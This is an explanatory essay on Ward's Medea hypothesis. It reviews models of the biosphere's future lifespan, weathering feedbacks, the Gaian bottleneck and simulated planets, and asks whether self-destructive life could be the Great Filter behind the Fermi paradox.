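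### How plants could run out of carbon dioxide

The Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years. Faster rock weathering will offset much of the warming, but only by removing carbon dioxide that plants need to grow.

Most plants use C3 photosynthesis, in which an enzyme called Rubisco captures carbon dioxide from the air inside the leaf. When the gas becomes too scarce, the plant loses as much carbon through respiration as it gains, and growth stops. Forecasters have usually put this limit at about 150 parts per million, though it varies with species and temperature and can be well under 100. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first concentrate the gas around Rubisco, and forecasters have usually put the limit for these plants at 10 parts per million.

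Ward thinks the collapse could begin as early as 500 million years from now. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, he expects C4 plants and succulents to take over from C3 forests before they starve too. Soils would then disappear, and nutrients from the land would stop reaching the sea. Animals would lose their food and later their oxygen. Citing the planetary scientist David Catling, Ward expects oxygen to fall to 1 per cent within 15 million years of the plants' extinction. Without plants to speed up weathering, carbon dioxide would build up again, and the heat would eventually kill the last microbes.

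That final step is a problem for Ward's hypothesis. If the planet overheats because plants have died out, then plants had been keeping it cool, and the microbes die after life's influence has weakened.

### Why the forecasts have lengthened

In 1982 Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years. Caldeira and Kasting (1992) explained in *The life span of the biosphere revisited* that this estimate had treated the C3 limit as the end of all life. They included C4 plants and arrived at about 900 million years. Most later estimates have been around a billion years or less.

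Ozaki and Reinhard estimated how long the air would keep its oxygen by modelling the carbon, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur cycles. They ran the model about 400,000 times with different settings, with each run starting at 600 million years before the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that roughly reproduced today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It stayed above 10 per cent for almost as long, because the final drop is abrupt. Animals would therefore have roughly a billion years at most, even if some plants lasted longer.

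Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, estimated that land plants could survive for up to another 1.86 billion years, partly because they revised the limits of what plants can endure. They used a minimum of 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide for C4 plants and a maximum temperature of 65 °C, where most earlier studies used 50 °C. They based the temperature limit on a grass from hot ground whose roots were heated to 65 °C for ten hours a day for weeks. The grass stayed healthy with the help of a fungus infected with a virus.

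They also changed the response of weathering to temperature. Caldeira and Kasting assumed that weathering increases by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 13.7 °C of warming. Most recent studies put the figure at 30 to 40 °C. At a given level of carbon dioxide, 10 °C of warming would then speed up weathering by about 40 per cent or less, rather than double it. So carbon dioxide does not have to fall as far to bring weathering back into balance with volcanic emissions.

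Plants also slow their own decline. Roots and soil organisms release carbon dioxide underground, which helps to dissolve rock. As plants decline, less of it is released, weathering slows, and more carbon dioxide stays in the air. This is a negative feedback, whereas Ward expects mostly positive ones. With the newer weathering figures, Graham and colleagues find that carbon dioxide stops falling about 1.1 billion years from now and then rises for several hundred million years. Heat eventually kills the plants. C3 plants still disappear after about 800 million years, or after 500 million with the older weathering figures, so Ward's date remains possible for most of today's plants.

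The hardier plants could also still starve. Graham and colleagues note one recent study that supports a strong response to temperature. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added the weathering of basalt on the ocean floor. If that process responds strongly to warming, the plants again die of starvation, and their remaining time falls by about 300 million years, to 1.5 billion. Random variation in volcanic activity could shorten it further. When that activity varied about as much as geologists have reconstructed, a sizeable share of the simulations with strong seafloor weathering ended early. Zhu and colleagues still think the plants probably have more than a billion years left.

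The newest estimate comes from a climate model that represents the atmosphere in three dimensions, including its clouds. Earlier forecasts mostly used a single global average or a few bands of latitude. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, found that these simpler models tend to exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun. In one extreme case, weathering holds the temperature constant, and carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years and 1 part per million in 1.84 billion. They tentatively suggest that cacti and similar plants, which store carbon dioxide at night, might survive at 1 part per million. In the other extreme case, carbon dioxide stays constant, and the planet reaches 50 °C in 1.68 billion years and 65 °C in 1.87 billion. In another three-dimensional model, however, a runaway greenhouse begins after only 1.1 billion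 years, as evaporating water traps more heat and drives further evaporation.

### The Earth without life

All these forecasts include life, so neither a long one nor a short one can show whether Ward is right. That requires a comparison with a lifeless Earth, which, as Harter pointed out, might have overheated long ago.

David Schwartzman, who later praised parts of Ward's book, and Tyler Volk argued in 1989 that life may have kept the Earth cool enough for complex organisms by speeding up weathering. The size of this effect depends on how much faster life makes rocks weather. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which vascular plants sped up weathering by a factor of roughly 2 to 10. Lenton and von Bloh (2001), in *Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere*, argue that the factor for all land life is at least 10 and may exceed 100. In one experiment they cite, weathering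 released 10 times as much calcium and 18 times as much magnesium in plots with red pines as in plots with only moss and lichen.

A rough calculation converts these factors into temperatures. In the older models, weathering is proportional to exp(ΔT/13.7) × (CO₂)^0.25, where ΔT is the warming in °C. On a lifeless Earth, heat and extra carbon dioxide together have to make up for the weathering lost without life. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, losing a factor of 2 warms the Earth by about 5 °C, a factor of 10 by about 18 °C, and a factor of 100 by about 35 °C. Today's average is about 15 °C, so the lifeless Earth could average anywhere from about 20 °C to about 50 °C.

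Lenton and von Bloh strengthened life's effect on weathering in Caldeira and Kasting's model. In the original, plants speed up weathering by a factor of about 1.6 and run short of carbon dioxide in about 850 million years. Raising the factor to about 7 lets complex life last 1.22 billion years, because weathering slows as the plants weaken. In a version with growing continents and slowing sea-floor spreading, a factor of 10 extends the remaining time from 500 million years to a billion.

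Very strong effects would help life last longer, but they would also make the planet depend on life to stay habitable. With a factor of about 31, the model Earth has two stable states today, a cool one with life and a hot one that complex life could not recolonise. Adding about 24,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide would tip the planet into the hot state at present, but in 800 million years less than 1,000 would be enough.

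Von Bloh (2008), in *Climate change 2*, also writes that the biosphere has maintained the temperatures it needs since the Cambrian explosion. He co-wrote the paper that Ward relies on for his argument about falling biomass, which reports no model run without life.

### Plants, animals and microbes

Lenton and von Bloh's results do not fully answer Ward's claim, because every run of their model passes through today's temperature and roughly today's carbon dioxide level. The results show that plants with a stronger effect on rock weathering will last longer from now on, but not how long plants could have lasted if life had never drawn the carbon dioxide down.

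Graham and colleagues come closer to testing Ward's claim by varying how much carbon dioxide volcanoes supply in their model. Halving this supply has the same effect as making rock weather twice as easily. If heat would otherwise kill the plants, faster weathering gives them more time, up to a maximum of 1.86 billion years. If plants would die from a lack of carbon dioxide, faster weathering shortens their time dramatically. Ward could be right about plants, but only if they starve this way, and most of the recent evidence on weathering makes heat the more likely cause of their death.

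Ward's thesis fails for animals, because they need oxygen and an Earth without photosynthesis would have almost none. Life also isn't driving the expected loss of oxygen. When Ozaki and Reinhard kept the Sun's brightness constant in their model, the long-term decline disappeared. When they removed land plants, oxygen lasted 1.04 billion years instead of 1.08 billion, a difference well within the uncertainty.

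Microbes can tolerate more heat than plants, and some don't need photosynthesis. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention estimates that single-celled life could survive at high altitudes and near the poles for up to 2.8 billion years. Low carbon dioxide should help it survive by keeping the planet cooler. In their simulations of Earth 2 billion years from now, the average temperature is 75 °C with 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but 27 °C with 11 parts per million. In the hotter case, Earth could eventually lose its oceans to space. The loss of oxygen might also protect the remaining water, since less oxygen means less ozone. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) suggests that with less ozone, the air below the stratosphere could be colder and let less water vapour escape upwards.

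It is uncertain how much of the microbes' extra time is due to life, because weathering also removes carbon dioxide without life, and most of the plants that speed it up will be gone by then. Franck and colleagues assumed that microbes do not speed up weathering, but Lenton challenged this in his review. If he is right, microbes will keep cooling the planet after the last plants have died.

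## Could self-destroying life be the Great Filter?

If life tends to destroy itself wherever it arises, most living planets may have died before anyone on them could build a radio telescope. That would help explain the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. Our galaxy contains billions of rocky planets, some of them billions of years older than Earth. A civilisation on one of those older planets would have had plenty of time to spread, yet nobody has found a trace of one.

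In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that something must make it very unlikely for a lifeless planet to lead to a visible, spreading civilisation. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes his illustration, which has eleven steps. Nine are difficult biological steps, and the other two are having a suitable star and planet, and developing a civilisation that does not destroy itself. If each step has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of passing them all is 0.01¹¹, or 1 in 10²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so we should expect roughly one success, which would be us. Some critics reply that the search for other civilisations has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues answer that a civilisation spreading across the galaxy should have been obvious by now.

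Hanson's biological steps are processes of trial and error that continue until they succeed or time runs out, rather than catastrophes. The chance of completing a step within a time t is 1 − e^(−ft), where 1/f is the average wait. A step that takes 30 billion years on average has about a 1 per cent chance of being completed in 0.3 billion. A planet where life never completes a step may still be full of microbes, whereas a Medean filter would leave it dead.

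### Who has linked Medea to the filter?

Ward has come close to making the connection himself. When Salon asked in 2022 what his hypothesis implies for the search for life on other planets, he asked whether life on Mars could have killed itself off and answered, "Of course it could." He reasoned that Mars is smaller than the Earth, with thinner air and fewer minerals, so microbes that damaged their environment would have had less margin for error. He did not mention the Great Filter. In *Rare Earth* (2000), Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee had already given a different explanation for the lack of signals from other civilizations, arguing that microbes may be common but complex life needs an unusual combination of planetary conditions.

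A commenter on the website Centauri Dreams stated the Medean version more directly, suggesting that "early life is often self-destructive". The commenter's example was the snowball Earth that followed photosynthesis, which might have been permanent if the Sun had been at a different stage of its life. Another saw the same events as negative feedback, because ice kills the organisms that remove carbon dioxide, and the gas then builds up again.

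Scholars do not seem to have developed this idea in detail. Nicholson and Mayne (2023) come closest, with a short discussion in *A Biotic Habitable Zone*. They consider whether their simulated planets support Ward's hypothesis and conclude that the planets do not.

### How deadly would life have to be?

A filter has to permanently stop nearly every planet from producing a civilisation. Earth's mass extinctions would not qualify, since some life survived all of them and eventually produced one.

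Suppose that life causes seven crises on every living planet, and that half of the planets survive each one. One planet in 128 would survive all seven. This is about as severe as one of Hanson's eleven steps, so the other ten would still need an explanation. For seven crises to be the whole filter, each would have to end life on about 99.93 per cent of the planets that reached it. If half of the planets survived each crisis, the whole filter would take 73 crises. Ward lists about a dozen for the Earth, and few of them can have come close to killing every microbe.

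Setbacks could still contribute to the Great Filter by using up time. Animals on Earth probably have about a billion years left, so if evolution had taken a billion years longer to produce intelligence, it might never have done so. Ward could cite the long slump in productivity after the Great Oxidation as such a delay, if life caused the slump.

But a collapse may also leave life more resilient. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, simulated species that help or harm one another at random and also warm or cool their planet. The ecosystems last for a while and then suddenly collapse. Most collapses leave survivors, so the next ecosystem starts with a wider range of species, which tends to make it more stable. When the planet's background temperature suited life, about 3 per cent of the simulations ended in total extinction. When it was much too warm, about 9 per cent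 did, and the share of surviving systems that had cooled their planet to a suitable temperature grew over time. These are abstract models with arbitrary units, so the percentages do not apply to real planets, but they show that life can become more secure over a history of repeated collapses.

### Why the Earth's survival says little about the odds

Korthof's objection that life on Earth has survived for billions of years is weak, because observers arise only where life has lasted. Whether half of all living planets survive long enough to produce observers or only one in a trillion does, all observers will find that life on their own planet has never died out. They therefore can't use that fact to tell how often life survives. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell remarks that cosmologists accept this effect, called observer selection, but that Earth scientists almost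 never mention it.

In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) tested how far luck could explain a long habitable history. He generated 100,000 imaginary planets and gave each a random set of feedbacks, which determined how quickly it warmed or cooled at any temperature between −10 and 60 °C. Each planet also had a slow trend towards warming or cooling, and suffered random shocks representing events such as asteroid impacts, eruptions and the ice ages that life has triggered. He ran each planet 100 times, with different starting temperatures and shocks, and counted a run as a success if the planet stayed within the temperature range for 3 billion years.

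About 9 per cent of the planets succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded all 100 times. Tyrrell also modelled a planet with no feedbacks, which failed in all 1,000 runs, and one with ideal stabilising feedbacks, which never failed. He concludes that the Earth needed both stabilising feedbacks and luck.

Overall, only 1.45 per cent of the runs succeeded. But a planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39 per cent chance of succeeding again, because the survivors tended to have better feedbacks. The Earth's survival therefore suggests that its feedbacks, including those that involve life, are probably better than average, but it isn't evidence that most living planets have feedbacks as good.

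The same result weakens the illustration with seven crises, which assumed that surviving one crisis doesn't change a planet's odds of surviving the next. If the first crisis ends life on the most fragile planets, later crises will end it on a smaller share of those that remain.

Tyrrell's simulations also show that a severe filter does not require life to be harmful. He assumed no bias towards stability or instability, yet planets stayed habitable in only about one run in 70. This is close to one of Hanson's 1 per cent steps, although the success rate varied greatly when Tyrrell changed his assumptions. If planets often become uninhabitable even when life is not harmful, their loss of habitability is not evidence for the Medea hypothesis.

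### The Gaian bottleneck

In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck*, Chopra and Lineweaver (2016) propose a filter that is nearly the opposite of Ward's. They think life may start easily on wet, rocky planets, but that these planets soon drift away from habitable conditions. Some overheat and lose their water to space, while others freeze. Life survives only if it evolves quickly enough to regulate greenhouse gases and the amount of sunlight the planet reflects. On most planets it evolves too slowly and dies out within about a billion years of the planet's formation.

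The weathering thermostat works best when rock is exposed to air and rain, and Chopra and Lineweaver cite an estimate that land covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the Earth's surface as late as 2.5 billion years ago. If young planets generally have little land, their thermostats may be too weak to keep them habitable without life.

Richard Dawkins once objected that, for Gaia to resemble an evolved organism, the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed. Chopra and Lineweaver accept this as a prediction.

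Under both hypotheses, the galaxy would be full of extinct microbes. If Ward is right, the dead planets would have stayed habitable for longer had life never begun, whereas in the Gaian bottleneck they would have become uninhabitable anyway. Astronomers might eventually be able to test this difference. Chopra and Lineweaver expect old planets with liquid water to be inhabited, because only life could have kept them habitable. A strong version of the Medea hypothesis implies that many such planets should be lifeless, having stayed habitable because life never began there.

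Chopra and Lineweaver list several weaknesses in their case. Early land may have been more extensive than they assume, so the thermostat could have worked without life. They also have to argue that regulation could plausibly have evolved on Earth but rarely evolves elsewhere. They compare it to the English language, whose history we can explain without expecting English to arise on other planets. The comparison shows only that regulation could be rare, without giving a reason to think it is.

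### Simulated planets that live or die

*Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) explores the bottleneck with a model called ExoGaia. Each imaginary planet has an atmosphere of up to eight chemicals, some of which warm the planet while others cool it. Geological reactions turn some chemicals into others. Microbes feed on one chemical and excrete another, and they grow fastest at a single preferred temperature. A new planet usually warms as gases build up, and the simulation introduces one species of microbe when the temperature is right. Most of the planets that become warm enough for life would soon become too hot if no microbes were introduced.

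The microbes cool the planet by consuming the atmosphere. If the planet is slightly colder than they prefer, the balance is stable because warming makes them multiply, and the larger population cools the planet again. If the planet is hotter than they prefer, warming kills microbes, which weakens the cooling and leads to further warming. Life therefore has to settle below its preferred temperature.

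Nicholson and colleagues sorted the planets into five classes:

- **Abiding:** life survives in every run.
- **Bottleneck:** life either dies out early or lasts until the end.
- **Critical:** life can establish itself but may die out at any time.
- **Doomed:** the planet reaches a suitable temperature, but life always fails to establish itself.
- **Extreme:** the planet never reaches a suitable temperature.

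The outcome depended heavily on how many geological reactions linked the chemicals. When there were many, they recycled the microbes' waste back into food, but when there were few, the microbes had to evolve the missing reactions themselves, and the system could break down if their population fell. Nicholson and colleagues modelled 100 planets at each of nine levels of connection and ran each planet 100 times. Life lasted in all 100 runs on only one planet at the lowest level, compared with 31 at the middle level and 77 at the highest.

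The Doomed planets look Medean. Their atmospheres trap little heat, so the microbes cool the planets too much by feeding, and the gases do not build up again before the microbes starve. More surprisingly, life usually did badly on planets that would have stayed at a suitable temperature without it. Of the 44 such planets among the 900, only one was Abiding, and most were Critical or Doomed.

Nicholson and Mayne later let species evolve different preferred temperatures. Some Doomed planets became habitable because microbes that tolerated the cold appeared in time. But across all the planets, this flexibility helped life early on and slightly reduced its chances later. Cold-loving species displaced their predecessors and cooled the planet further, which allowed species that preferred even lower temperatures to follow. The temperature tended to fall to about the lowest level at which life could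 still regulate it.

They argue that the Doomed planets do not support Ward's hypothesis, because life there never becomes fully integrated with its planet. On most planets, life has to establish regulation quickly or the planet becomes uninhabitable, a result they call "incompatible with a view that life is inherently self-destructive". They conclude that the same behaviour can help or harm life, depending on the planet.

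This is a good argument against the word "inherently", but a weaker one against a Medean filter. A planet whose microbes kill themselves off before they are fully established will still never produce a civilisation. The model also favours Gaia by design, because most of its planets overheat without life. Nicholson and Mayne chose this setup partly because other models suggest that a lifeless Earth would be much hotter. But they left out any geological thermostat, to be sure that any regulation came from life. Ward believes that the Earth has a good physical thermostat and that life keeps upsetting it, and ExoGaia cannot represent that situation. The 44 planets that did not need life's help come closest to it, and life did worst on those.

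### What fossils on Mars would mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that finding life on Mars would be bad news. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, so its origin could not be the Great Filter. The filter would then be more likely to lie ahead of us. Wilman and colleagues quote his hope that Mars is sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

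Chopra and Lineweaver reply that the implications of finding Martian microbes depend on whether they are still alive. Living microbes might be bad news, since they would show that life can both start and last on a second planet. Extinct microbes would not be bad news, because they would suggest that life often starts but dies out early, and life on Earth has already passed that stage. Extinct microbes would be equally reassuring if the early filter were Medean.

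Fossils alone could not show which of these filters had killed the Martian microbes, or whether either had. Mars lost most of its atmosphere, which could have killed them whatever they did. To support Ward, researchers would need evidence that the microbes had changed the climate before they died out, and that Mars would otherwise have stayed habitable for longer. They would also need to show that neither planet's life had come from the other, which Chopra and Lineweaver expect to be difficult.

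### Intelligent life as threat and remedy

If the hardest step was the survival of young microbial life, our future may be no harder than our past. If the hardest step comes after the appearance of technology, we have yet to face it. Ward's claims about Mars, the oxygen crisis and the early snowball Earths suggest an early filter, while his claims about people suggest a late one.

Ward sees humanity as the latest Medean force. In the Salon interview, he said that any species will take all the resources it can, and that humans are the first with the technology to succeed. In the abstract of a talk, he blamed the present decline in the diversity and amount of life on life's own "biocidal" tendencies. This is his Darwinian argument applied to humans, and it would also apply to technological species elsewhere.

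Wilman and colleagues describe a late filter of this kind, the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox, in which civilisations that try to grow exponentially across the galaxy exhaust their resources and collapse before anyone detects them. Growth could cause trouble much sooner. If the world's energy use kept rising by 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would begin to warm the Earth by about 2250.

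But exponential growth is not inevitable. Wilman and colleagues also describe a future in which both the population and the energy each person uses level off. Solar panels on less than a tenth of the Earth's land could supply enough energy to give several times today's population a good standard of living. A late filter would require almost every civilisation to miss the option of levelling off, whatever its biology or politics.

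A civilisation can also destroy itself without making its planet uninhabitable. Nuclear war, for example, might end ours and leave microbes almost untouched. Self-destruction of this kind would be enough for a late filter, and Hanson's eleven steps already include it, but it would not show that life shortens the time its planet stays habitable. Ward's forecast that plants will eventually starve does concern habitability, but the starvation comes too late to act as the filter. It is at least 500 million years away, and a civilisation that lasted even a small fraction of that time could have spread to other stars.

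Ward also regards intelligence as the only possible remedy. He warns that life will hasten its own end "if left unchecked", and only a species that understands the danger could check it deliberately. In principle, people could limit the damage they do now, and their distant descendants could release carbon dioxide from limestone when plants ran short of it, or shade the planet from a brighter Sun. If such measures can work, natural selection does not make self-destruction inevitable for every technological species, and the late filter requires another reason why nearly all of them fail.
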